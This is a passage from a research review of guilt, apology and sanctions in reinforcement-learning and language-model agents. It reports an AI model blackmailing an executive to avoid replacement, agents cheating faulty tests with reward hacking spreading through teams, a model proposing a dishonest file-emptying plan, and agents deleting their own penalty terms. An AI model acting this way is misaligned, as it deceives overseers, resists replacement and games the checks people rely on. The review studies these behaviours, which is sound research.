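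The difficulty arises when the partner always defects. The learner estimates what its partner expects from its own past behaviour, so if it keeps helping, it will estimate that the defector expects help, which is worth 2 points. If the learner then defects, the defector gets 0 and the learner again loses 2θ. When θ is above 0.5, this loss is larger than the 1 point per round the learner loses by helping, so it keeps helping. With θ set to 200, it would almost never stop.

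The 2020 experiments had little chance of revealing the problem. Most of them paired guilt-averse agents with each other. Some mixed one guilt-averse agent with agents that became more likely to hunt stag after a round in which both players made the same choice. In small groups, the guilt-averse agent raised rewards, but these partners could learn to cooperate, and the game rewarded them for doing so.

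### Fixed moral rewards and selfish partners

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents in the prisoner's dilemma, including with selfish partners. Their agents were Q-learners that could see both players' previous moves. Each pair played 100 runs of 10,000 rounds.

A "deontological" learner lost 5 points if it defected against a partner that had cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise got 0. Another learner gained 5 points whenever it cooperated. A "utilitarian" learner received the sum of both players' payoffs, an equality learner received more when the two payoffs were closer together, and a mixed learner combined the equality reward with the reward for cooperating.

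All of these agents except the equality learner always ended up cooperating with one another, but a selfish learner exploited them in every run. The equality learner protected itself by defecting against selfish partners, but it also ended up in mutual defection with its own kind in half the runs. With longer training, it slowly learned to cooperate.

How often selfish partners exploited the others depended heavily on the game. The rate was 56–57% in the volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, and at most 43% in a stag hunt. A guilt term that looks safe in a stag hunt could therefore leave an agent defenceless in a prisoner's dilemma.

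The deontological learner may have been exploited because moral rewards replaced the game's payoffs in this experiment, rather than because the penalty was fixed. After its partner defected, the learner got 0 whether it cooperated or defected, so its continued cooperation with selfish partners seems to depend on how the program broke ties. If the designers had added the same penalty to the game's payoffs, the learner would have earned 2 points for defecting against a persistent defector and 1 for cooperating, which would have given it a reason to stop cooperating. This would be the conditional penalty that protects an agent in the simple donation game.

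A follow-up, *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (2024), found that some types of moral agent could steer selfish learners towards cooperation in mixed populations. The make-up of a population affects what its selfish members learn, so exploitation in isolated pairs is only part of how moral and selfish agents interact.

### The missing comparison with an equal fixed penalty

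The group tests by Nguyen and colleagues (2020) and the experiments by Tennant and colleagues (2023) happen to use the same stag hunt payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 1. Pairs of learners with the fixed penalty of 5 cooperated in every run, which gives the two players the maximum joint payoff of 10, so guilt could not have improved the result.

The comparison between guilt-averse agents and agents with a fixed penalty is suggestive but not controlled. The guilt-averse agents met random partners from a group and kept an interest in their own payoffs, while the fixed-penalty agents had one partner and no such interest. The learning methods also differed. Guilt might still lead to cooperation sooner than a fixed penalty does, or hold up better when partners change.

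Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, came closer to a direct test. They took their guilt weight from an experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves, and periodically rated their happiness. Mehta and Shah estimated that a partner's bad result lowered a participant's happiness by 1.118 points more, on a scale of 0 to 100, when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had.

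They then trained pairs of agents on a similar task. The agents took turns deciding for both, and a decider that chose the lottery lost w times the amount by which its partner's result fell short of the lottery's average. The four conditions differed only in w:

| Weight w | Label in the paper | Safe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Zero | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | Uniform | 15.0% |
| 1 | Oracle | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | NeuroGuilt | 45.9% |

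People in the original experiment chose the safe option for themselves and a partner 48.4% of the time. Mehta and Shah conclude that a weight taken from human data matches human choices better than one picked by a designer.

The human data only weakly support the guilt estimate of 1.118. Its standard error is 7.39 and its p-value is 0.44, so the data are compatible with no guilt effect. The estimate is a drop in happiness per bad outcome, while the weight w in the agents' reward multiplies a shortfall in payoff, and there is no obvious reason why the two should be equal. Safe choices rose steadily with w, so an engineer trying different values would probably have found a slightly better match at around 1.17. Each condition had only one training run, which makes it hard to tell small differences from chance.

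The "uniform" condition, which the paper presents as a fixed penalty, is the guilt formula with a smaller weight. The experiment therefore compares four strengths of one penalty rather than guilt with a fixed penalty. It shows that the strength matters, which any designer of a fixed penalty would also have to find out.

A proper control would be easy to add. It would be an agent that loses a flat 8.4 points every time it chooses the lottery. The lottery's two results are typically about 15 points above and below its average, and the partner gets the worse one half the time, so at a weight of 1.118 the guilty agent's expected deduction is also about 8.4 points. The two agents would therefore have the same incentive in a typical round. They would differ only in that the guilty agent's expected deduction depends on how much the partner could lose. It would be about 5.6 points when the results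 are 10 points from the average and 11.2 when they are 20 points from it. If the guilty agent then made better choices, the cause would be a penalty proportional to the harm, and designers can build that into an ordinary penalty without modeling guilt.

Wolfe and Plotkin note that randomness in learning can help selfish agents avoid mutual defection, much as differences in learning rates do. Researchers who compare agents that feel guilt with only one kind of selfish learner may therefore credit guilt with cooperation that a change to the learning process would have produced without it.

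### Learners that dislike being ahead

In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues gave learners a dislike of inequality, a motive that economists had already used to explain human generosity. Each agent i keeps a running total e of every agent's rewards, in which older rewards count for less. In a group of N agents, its shaped reward is

u_i = r_i − (α/(N−1)) Σ max(0, e_j − e_i) − (β/(N−1)) Σ max(0, e_i − e_j)

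where r_i is its ordinary reward and the sums run over the other agents. The α term penalises it for being behind the others, and the β term for being ahead of them.

The dislike of being ahead resembles guilt in some situations. In Clean Up, one of the test games, apples grow only if somebody cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so selfish learners leave it to others, and the apples stop growing. An agent that eats while others clean gets ahead of them and loses reward through β, which gives it a reason to take a turn cleaning. But β also penalises an agent that gets ahead through luck or hard work, and in this respect the term is closer to survivor guilt than to guilt about a wrong.

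Agents that dislike getting less than others have a reason to punish those who take too much, for instance in Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave enough uneaten. Hughes and colleagues' learners cooperated better than selfish ones in games of this kind, but Tennant and colleagues note that other types of agent could exploit prosocial learners of this sort.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, returned to these games and found a flaw in the original design. When they gave five agents in Clean Up a strong penalty for being ahead, the agents stopped eating apples altogether. This is probably because an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though the cleaner will soon have apples to eat too, so the simplest way to avoid being ahead is to eat nothing. The researchers had to use a weak penalty to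 get any harvest from this design.

In their alternative, agents could no longer see one another's rewards, so each learned to predict its own rewards and used the predictions to judge how others were doing. Each agent also estimated what the others could expect to earn later. With both changes, inequity-averse agents in Clean Up produced more apples than those using the original design, and the poorest agent's return more than doubled. The estimate of future earnings probably accounts for most of the improvement, since it corrects the misjudgement of cleaners.

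The new agents also shared the work unusually well. The most productive group in the study, whose agents gained reward when others did well, produced about 1,530 apples per episode, but its two poorest members did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The inequity-averse group with the look-ahead produced about 12% fewer apples, and each member did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples. A penalty for being ahead can therefore be useful to a designer who cares about how the work is divided as well as how much cooperation there is.

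These results did not carry over to every setting. In Commons Harvest, an agent that fires its beam at another loses 1 point, and its target loses 50. Inequity-averse agents that saw the others' true rewards ended with an average group return of −1,935, because they almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. When Mohamed and colleagues let agents see only the part of the map around them, the look-ahead that had restored cooperation in Clean Up undermined it so badly that cooperation collapsed. The agents misjudged one another's prospects and reacted to inequalities that did not exist. A guilt term based on harm to others would face a similar problem, because the agent would have to estimate that harm accurately.

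### Sanctions, contracts and bonuses

Other experiments leave the agent's motives largely selfish and change what happens to it. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), agents could zap one another, and every zap was public. The first zap froze its target for 25 steps, and a second one soon afterwards removed the target for another 25 steps and deducted 10 points from its score.

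Each agent used the public record to learn which behaviour the group tended to punish. It then received a bonus for zapping in line with the group and a penalty, usually twice as large, for zapping out of line. These bonuses and penalties applied only to the agent's conduct as an enforcer, so an agent that shirked lost nothing unless others zapped it. Conscience plays much the same role among the monitors in Dutta and colleagues' model.

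These agents were tested in a version of Clean Up and in a game about planting berries. In both games, their groups earned more than groups of ordinary learners, even after subtracting the losses from punishment. The agents did not zap less overall, so the gain must have come from a change in when and whom they zapped. Agents that learned only from the zaps they personally saw also did better than ordinary learners, but by less.

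Some of the resulting norms were poor. In the berry game, each colour of berry grew faster the more of it there was, so a group did best by planting a single colour. Half the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green, but some groups settled on blue because early chance patterns of planting and punishment reinforced themselves. The agents also had to stop updating their idea of the norm partway through training. Otherwise, group returns rose early and then fell, perhaps because agents forgot how to judge offences that had become rare.

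Contracts give agents more say in the rules that bind them. In Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents, and the rule takes effect only if everyone accepts it. Their first example is the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report, with 2 points subtracted from every payoff. The contract makes a defector pay 1.5 points to a cooperating partner. With the 2 points added back, the game becomes:

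| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | 0.5 |
| Defect | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating now earns 0.5 more whatever the partner does. Selfish agents would accept the contract, because each expects 1 with it and 0 without it. The transfer has to exceed c, as guilt or a fixed penalty does, but it also benefits the victim, which ends up with 0.5 instead of the −1 it would get if the defector lost the 1.5 points to guilt.

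Christoffersen and colleagues prove a much more general result. If agents can observe the whole game, one agent proposes the contract, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. (An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if no agent could gain by changing its plan at any point in the game.) The result doesn't guarantee fairness, since the proposer can keep all the gains from the contract. It can also fail when more than one agent may make proposals.

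In experiments with two, four and eight agents, contracts led to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In more complicated games, ordinary training sometimes settled on poor contracts, so the researchers had agents practise under randomly chosen contracts before choosing between contracts. With this method, groups did at least as well in those games as a single controller trained to run all the agents, except in a harvesting game where two agents had so much space that they hardly needed to cooperate.

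These contracts avoid the need for guilt partly because agents in the simulation cannot break them. Once agents accept a contract, the simulation changes their rewards automatically. Outside a simulation, someone would have to detect defections and collect payments. The researchers also designed the possible contracts by hand, for example by deciding in advance that agents could pay one another for cleaning.

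A designer can also reward cooperation instead of penalising defection. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) gave learning agents that manage electricity use a bonus based on what they had given up by cooperating, with no element of guilt. Agents with the bonus found the better of two equilibria more often than agents without it, which tended to settle on the worse one. In a simpler version of the task, agents with the bonus learned to take turns.

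### Which selection schemes keep prosocial rewards

In all of the experiments above, people chose the extra reward terms. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) let the terms evolve in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. Each agent learned within its lifetime from the apples it collected plus an extra reward, which a very small neural network calculated from how well every player had been doing. Over a longer period, the researchers copied and mutated the more successful networks.

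The extra reward affected what an agent learned but, unlike the guilt cost γ, did not count towards the agent's fitness, which depended on apples collected minus losses from punishment. A prosocial term could therefore lower fitness only by changing behaviour.

Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played Clean Up and a harvesting game. Random matching grouped agents regardless of how cooperative they were, while assortative matching grouped cooperative agents together. The results below are for agents that received extra rewards based on what players had recently earned.

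| Matching | Extra reward | What selection favoured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Agents with high returns | No reward in Clean Up, about 400 in the harvesting game |
| Random | Separate for each agent | Agents with high returns | No better in Clean Up, moderately better in the harvesting game |
| Assortative | None | Agents with high returns | The same as random matching with no extra reward |
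| Assortative | Separate for each agent | Agents with high returns | Very high group reward |
| Random | Shared by the whole group | Reward terms with high group returns | About as high as with assortative matching |

With random matching and separate reward terms, evolution tended to make the terms selfish, because an agent that cares about others does the cleaning and the agents that benefit are as likely to be selfish as not. Prosocial terms did well when their benefits went mainly to agents with similar terms, or when selection was based on how the whole group performed. In the second case, the evolved terms worked about as well as the inequity aversion that Hughes and colleagues designed by hand.

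Assortative matching plays a similar role to clustering in the 2025 guilt simulations, but here the organiser matched agents by their actual records, such as how much cleaning each had done in the last episode. Agents in an open system could not count on such an honest measure. The shared reward term avoids this problem, but someone must be able to give every agent in a group the same motive and measure the group's total return. A company that runs all the agents could do that, but separate companies with competing agents probably could not.

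The terms that evolved were not obviously forms of guilt. In Clean Up, Wang and colleagues found that a simple term rewarding an agent when others were rewarded was enough. The term that evolved in the harvesting game was more complicated, perhaps because agents there also had to keep others from taking too many apples. The networks received only information about rewards, so they could not have evolved a penalty for a particular act or for harm that the agent itself had caused.

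## Apology, emotion and punishment in language-model agents

The learners described so far started with no concept of an apology. Language-model agents are programs in which a model such as Claude or GPT, trained on large amounts of human writing, chooses actions by generating text. These agents apologise readily, although nobody has given them a guilt cost or a guilt term.

Rosenstock's objection that such an apology is "basically free" therefore applies to agents that companies are building now. Science News also reports her worry that a misaligned AI whose inner workings nobody can inspect might fake remorse and then offend again. In her model with O'Connor, that AI would be a faker whose apologies always succeed.

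### What a verifiable cost could be

AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word. At $10 per million tokens, a 40-token apology costs the agent's owner 0.04 cents. A payment could replace the guilt cost γ only if it exceeded the gain from defecting and the partner could verify it.

Money could meet both conditions. The owner might leave a deposit with a third party, which would pass some of it to the victim after a defection. The partner could also set a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve but very little to check, though this would waste electricity and help nobody, much like γ in the models. Or the agent could give up something it needs for its work, such as part of its quota of searches, if the platform confirmed the loss.

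The language model may be indifferent to these losses, but an owner who keeps losing deposits has a reason to retrain or replace the agent. Selection works in roughly the same way in the evolutionary models.

### What agents do after apologising

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents cooperate after they apologise. One of the researchers, The Anh Han, also worked on the 2025 guilt model.

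Each trial began with a finished round of the prisoner's dilemma whose outcome the researchers had fixed. They told two copies of the same model who had cooperated and who had defected. Each copy decided separately whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and picked a reason from a list that included remorse and repairing trust. The two agents then saw each other's decisions and chose whether to cooperate in the next round, which ended the trial. The study included 8,640 trials with GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

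In the standard version, two cooperators lost 2 points each and two defectors lost 6 each, while a lone defector lost nothing and its victim lost 10. A "mild" version raised the loss for mutual defection to 8. A "harsh" version made that change too and raised the loss for mutual cooperation to 5.

In the first experiment, apologising carried no penalty. In the second, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points as compensation. The table shows what happened after one agent defected against a cooperator and apologised. The last two columns cover only the trials with compensation.

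| | Free apology: apologiser cooperated | Free apology: victim cooperated | Trials with compensation | Compensation: apologiser cooperated | Compensation: victim cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 36% | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 60% | 3% |

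A free apology was a good guide to what GPT-5.5 and Gemini would do next. Both apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. They nearly always cooperated after apologising, but their victims were much less forgiving.

Claude apologised less consistently, but its apologies somewhat predicted cooperation. After exploiting a cooperator, it cooperated in 73% of the trials in which it apologised and 41% of those in which it did not. Mistral was sometimes less likely to cooperate after apologising. After mutual defection, it cooperated 49% of the time if it had apologised and 94% if it had not. It also apologised almost every time its partner had exploited it, and then usually defected.

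The agents' stated reasons were no more reliable. When Claude had exploited its partner and cited repairing trust as its reason, about 74% of trials with a record of the previous round ended in mutual cooperation, compared with about 23% for Mistral.

The best sign that compensation mattered comes from Gemini. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated in the next round whether or not it had offered compensation. The victim cooperated in all eight trials with compensation but in only four of the 22 without it. This is only an association, because Gemini chose when to pay and what to write. Claude's results show the opposite pattern. Both agents cooperated in three of the 14 trials with compensation and nine of the 16 without it.

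Two features of the experiment make the failures hard to interpret. The agents saw defection as "Option A" and cooperation as "Option B", and some of Claude's messages proposed mutual Option A as a way to cooperate. In those trials, Claude may have misread the game rather than broken a promise. The harsh version also doesn't meet the usual requirement that steady cooperation must beat taking turns exploiting each other, because agents lose an average of 5 points per round either way. Claude and Mistral cooperated least in that version.

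### How the agents compare with the evolutionary strategies

GPT-5.5 came closest to the repairing strategy, DGC. After exploiting a partner, it nearly always paid and then cooperated. Mistral often behaved like the unrepentant strategy, DGD. It also paid after every mutual defection, and 21 of those 30 trials ended in mutual defection again.

There are also signs of social guilt. GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude offered compensation only to partners that had cooperated. Claude's free apologies also depended on its partner's earlier behaviour. After mutual defection, Claude apologised about 98% of the time if both agents had apologised in the round before, but 42% of the time if only Claude had.

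However, this study could not test the models' central prediction, which is that insincere agents are kept out when making amends loses them more than they gained by defecting. Exploiting a cooperator saved an agent 2 points in two versions of the game and 5 in the third, or 3 on average. Mistral transferred an average of 3.5 points after exploiting a cooperator and still defected in 40% of trials. In an evolutionary model, an agent that kept doing this would lose ground to others. Here, the researchers displayed the adjusted penalties but did not carry them into any later payoff, so giving compensation disadvantaged an agent almost as little as apologizing did.

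The agents also played only against copies of themselves, so none faced an insincere agent running a different model. GPT-5.5 and Gemini restored cooperation after mutual defection in nearly every trial without paying anything, which works well when both agents are sincere. Pairing GPT-5.5 with Mistral would be more revealing. In the second experiment, GPT-5.5 agents went back to cooperating in 58 of 60 trials after being exploited, so Mistral might do well against them.

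### Regretful faces

A partner can also show remorse without words. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner with a virtual face. The partner played either generously or extortionately (cooperating just enough to keep the model cooperating). The models were also told that the partner's reputation was good, bad or unknown.

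After each round, each model received a picture of its partner's face. A "cooperative" partner looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after exploiting the model. A "competitive" partner looked happy after exploiting the model and regretful after mutual cooperation, as if it had missed a chance to exploit the model.

Facial expressions influenced an older group of models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o), which cooperated about 55% of the time when their partner's expressions were cooperative and 44% when they were competitive. The newer group (Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2) consisted of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Expressions had no significant overall effect on these models (p = 0.47), but the partner's conduct had a large one. They cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones.

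In one explanation, for example, Claude 4.6 said its partner's regretful look suggested "genuine remorse", but it defected anyway so that the partner would not learn that it could keep exploiting Claude. Defecting is sensible when an agent can display remorse without giving anything up, and Rosenstock and O'Connor's model supports it. Designers who give an agent a remorseful manner should therefore not expect that manner to help much when the agent deals with newer models.

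The study does not isolate regret, which always appeared in a pattern with joy and anger. De Melo and colleagues also found signs that faces still influenced the newer models when the partner's reputation and conduct conflicted. The two groups of models differ in their training as well as in whether they reason, so something other than reasoning may have caused the change.

### Reported anger and costly punishment

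In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied the punisher's emotions. Their participants were 1,159 people and 4,068 agents built on four language models. Each saw someone divide 30 points with another person and could then cut the divider's earnings to zero. Punishing required giving up between 0 and 9 of the participant's own 10 points. Before deciding whether to punish, most participants rated how pleasant and how intense their emotion was.

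After unfair splits, the models' self-reports showed stronger negative emotion than people's, and the models punished more. People weighed the unfairness against the cost of punishing, while the models tended to punish any unequal split, even 16 to 14, and cost affected their decisions less. The reasoning models in the study, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other models but less sensitive than people.

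To find out whether emotion caused the punishment, the researchers removed the emotion question for some participants. Those who had to report their emotion punished more. The increase was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini.

This shows that asking a model to report an emotion changes what it does. It is weaker evidence that the model had an emotion-like state before it was asked. A language model's earlier answers are part of the text it responds to, so a model that has just given a very negative rating may punish because punishment fits that rating. The low sensitivity to cost is also less surprising than it sounds, since the points had no use outside the game.

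The emotion studied was anger at someone else's conduct, which leads to punishment. Guilt would instead lead the offender to give something up. A similar experiment could test this by asking some agents to rate their guilt after defecting and then offering them a chance to repair the damage.

### Emotional states inside a model

Researchers can look at a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They fed the stories back into the model, recorded which patterns of activity went with each emotion, and strengthened or weakened those patterns to see what changed.

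In one test, an early version of the model played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It used blackmail in 22% of trials across a set of such scenarios. Strengthening the pattern for desperation raised the rate, and strengthening the pattern for calm lowered it. Desperation also made the model cheat more on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, sometimes with no emotional language in its reasoning. An agent's choices can therefore depend on an emotion-like state that its words don't reveal, and it can also express an emotion that has little effect on what it does.

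Unpleasant states had different effects. Desperation made misconduct more likely, but weakening the pattern for nervousness made blackmail more common, so something like apprehension seems to have restrained the model. Anthropic's account does not include a similar test for guilt, which could plausibly either restrain misconduct or encourage it.

There is some evidence that models represent guilt while they misbehave. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A feature here is a pattern that researchers extract from a model's activity and label by what activates it. This one was active on words such as "dishonest" while the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. It may only have represented the plan's dishonesty, and it evidently did not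 stop the model from proposing the plan. The feature could still help a monitor detect rule-breaking.

These patterns also differ from human guilt in how long they last. According to Anthropic, they mostly represent the emotion relevant to what the model is currently reading or writing, and do not track a lasting mood. In the 2017 model, the guilt counter stays raised until the agent gives up some of its payoff. A language-model agent would probably need to keep such a counter in its written record.

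Anthropic favours composure over self-punishment in its practical suggestions. It proposes training models on examples of resilience under pressure and teaching them not to associate failed tests with desperation. It also warns that training a model to suppress emotional expression could teach it to hide its internal states. A designer who penalised every sign of distress after a mistake could therefore make the agent harder to monitor. Rewarding displays of remorse might have the same effect, since a model could learn to produce them whatever its internal state.

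### Training with a fixed penalty

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, changed a language model's behaviour without referring to emotion. They trained it by reinforcement learning on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, using moral rewards like those in their 2023 experiments. One version lost 3 points whenever it defected against a partner that had just cooperated. This penalty depends on the partner's conduct, as social guilt does.

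The moral rewards worked, and they could also make a model unlearn a selfish strategy from earlier training. Some of the learned behaviour carried over to other games with two players and two moves, but these are fairly similar to the training game. *MoralReason* (2025) tested broader transfer, using reinforcement learning to train models on moral dilemmas written in prose. Training in rule-based ethics raised a model's score for choosing the rule-based answer in unfamiliar dilemmas by 0.45, to 0.66.

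A model loses nothing by choosing the right answer to a written dilemma, however. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) placed language-model agents in repeated games with an explicit moral context and found that they often failed to act morally, particularly when doing so meant a loss. A penalty trained into the model should be tested under the same conditions. Nobody seems to have compared such a penalty with a guilt term of equal size in a language model, a control also missing from the experiments with simpler learners.

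### Sanctions that agents can use or avoid

Language-model agents do not always use sanctions when they are available. In the public goods game of *Corrupted by Reasoning*, seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute. The game increased each group's contributions by 60% and shared them among its members, so with all seven in one group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed.

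Agents that joined the institution with sanctions could spend a token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1. Some results were:

| | Average contribution | Share choosing sanctions | Share contributing 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
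| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

People in the original version of the game contributed 18.3 tokens on average, and most of them ended up in the institution with sanctions. They punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, but every language model used rewards more often than punishments. The most cooperative models hardly punished at all, so fear of punishment is unlikely to explain their generosity.

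This seems to contradict *Outraged AI*, in which models punished more readily than people. But the agents in that study were outside observers who could only punish or accept, whereas here they could reward good conduct and had to keep dealing with those they punished. A designer shouldn't assume from either study that agents will enforce a rule in a new setting.

The free-riders were all reasoning models, and the paper suggests that better reasoning can reduce cooperation. Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and o1-preview played only one run. The newer reasoning models in de Melo and colleagues' study cooperated with generous partners in 91% of rounds, although GPT-5.2 always defected against them in the last round. Reasoning may just make agents more responsive to incentives. If so, they should cooperate when a penalty makes it worthwhile, and look for ways around the penalty when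 they can leave.

### Cheating that spreads after it has been caught

A sanction is supposed to discourage other agents as well as the offender. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with teams of programming agents. Each problem came with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade agents to cheat the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete. Most experiments used a single model, gpt-5.6-luna.

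When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When the team's shared record showed that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented this. An AI reviewer caught 171 of 172 cheats, so the record nearly always marked the cheat as rejected, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw it there also cheated. In another experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a notice that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalised.

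In the evolutionary models, agents copy strategies that score well, so lowering a cheater's score slows the spread of cheating. The language-model agents often copied a cheat that had failed. One likely reason is that the record showed them how to pass a faulty test that honest code could not pass. An honest agent could expect rejection too, so rejecting the cheat did not make honesty look better. The announced penalty was also vague, and it came in the same line as the reversal, so its separate effect cannot be judged.

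Warnings reduced cheating more, provided they came early. After an honest teammate named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, but 82% did when it showed that the cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12% with warnings and 30% without them.

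The choice of model could matter more than any of these measures. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. It didn't need a warning or a penalty to do so, at least on this kind of task.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Guilt can change people's conduct long after the event, but a language-model agent keeps a lesson only if it remains in the conversation, in written notes or in the model's training. Vaid's experiments suggest that notes do little to pass on habits, at least bad ones. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A resolution to behave better might also fade when passed on through notes, but Vaid did not test that.

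*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) provides some evidence on what happens when a model revises its own instructions. In the game, two agents each choose among several options. One of each agent's options is secretly unsafe, and only its partner can look up which one. An agent that looks this up for its partner loses points, usually 0.10, and gives up the chance to earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own.

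In one test, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour so that a lookup brought the team 1 point, and varied the agent's share of that point. With a fee of 0.10, the agent gains from looking up the danger only if its share is above 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this calculation almost exactly. Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the danger in 46% of the decisions where doing so would lose it points, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%, although both understood the payoffs perfectly. In their explanations, they sometimes acknowledged the loss and gave priority to protecting the other agent. Some models will therefore give up points to help a partner without any guilt term, though the points are again only numbers in a game.

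Malenfant then let models review the records and scores of their own play and propose better instructions for themselves. One of them, Muse Spark 1.1, raised the team's success rate from 22% to 100% and cut its lookup rate from 51% to 0.3%. In the practice games, the unsafe option was always the one that looked most valuable, so a model following the revised instructions could avoid it without a lookup. When Malenfant removed that pattern, success fell to 12.5%, and when the least valuable option became the unsafe one, it fell to zero.

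The lookup is not a self-punishment term, but it has the same weakness, since it lowers the score of the agent that performs it. Muse Spark could get rid of the fee just by keeping whichever instructions scored best, without objecting to it. Theories of self-modification usually concern agents that predict the effects of changing their objective, whereas Muse Spark lost the lookup by trial and error.

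The result depended on the method used to score the revisions. Malenfant also tried replaying each game with and without the lookup and crediting instructions for the difference the lookup made. Under this method, Muse Spark and Claude Opus 4.8 kept paying for the information, passing it on and using it, even after the link between value and danger changed.

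## Whether an agent that can rewrite its objective would keep self-punishment

Whether Muse Spark kept paying for lookups depended on how Malenfant scored its instructions. Similarly, whether an agent that could remove its own guilt term would do so depends on what evaluates the change.

### One deletion, evaluated in four ways

Suppose an agent's partner cooperates. The agent earns 1 point by cooperating and 2 by defecting, but its objective subtracts a guilt penalty of 1.1 for defecting. Defecting is then worth only 0.9 to the agent, so it cooperates. Before the next round, it gets a chance to delete the guilt term. If it deleted the term, it would defect.

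| What evaluates the deletion | Score with the term | Score without it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's present objective | 1 | 0.9 | Keeps it |
| The reward the agent will later receive | 1 | 2 | Deletes it |
| Selection on earnings, when partners cannot see the deletion | 1 | 2 | Deletes it |
| Selection on earnings, when partners see the deletion and defect in reply | 1 | 0 | Keeps it |

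Defection earns a reward of 2, and the guilt term subtracts 1.1. An agent deciding whether to delete that term can predict that it would defect afterwards. If it judges this defection by its present objective, which includes guilt, the defection scores 0.9, less than cooperation, so the agent keeps the term. An agent that maximises later reward scores the same defection at 2, because the guilt term will be gone by then, so it deletes the term.

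Under selection, no agent has to evaluate its own guilt term, because guiltless agents earn more and others copy them. An agent with the term never defects, so it never incurs the guilt penalty, but it still falls behind because it passes up the extra point from defecting. If partners can see that an agent has deleted the term, however, both sides defect and the guiltless agent earns 0.

Deleting the term gains a full point of later reward, while keeping it gains only 0.1 by the present objective, the amount by which the guilt cost exceeds c. If carrying the term used up more than 0.1 points per round, for instance in computing time, an agent judging by its present objective would delete it too. If the guilt cost were 0.8, the agent would defect with or without the term, so both futures would score 1.2 by its present objective and it would have no reason to keep the term.

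### The argument for goal preservation

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to protect its goals. An agent is more likely to achieve its current goal if its future versions also pursue it, so the agent has a reason not to change that goal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument as a theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and identified two kinds of agent for which the argument fails.

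In their model, an agent chooses two things at each step: an action in the world, and the utility function it will use from the next step on. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. A "realistic" agent values an edit at

V = E[u(h₁) + δu(h₂) + δ²u(h₃) + …]

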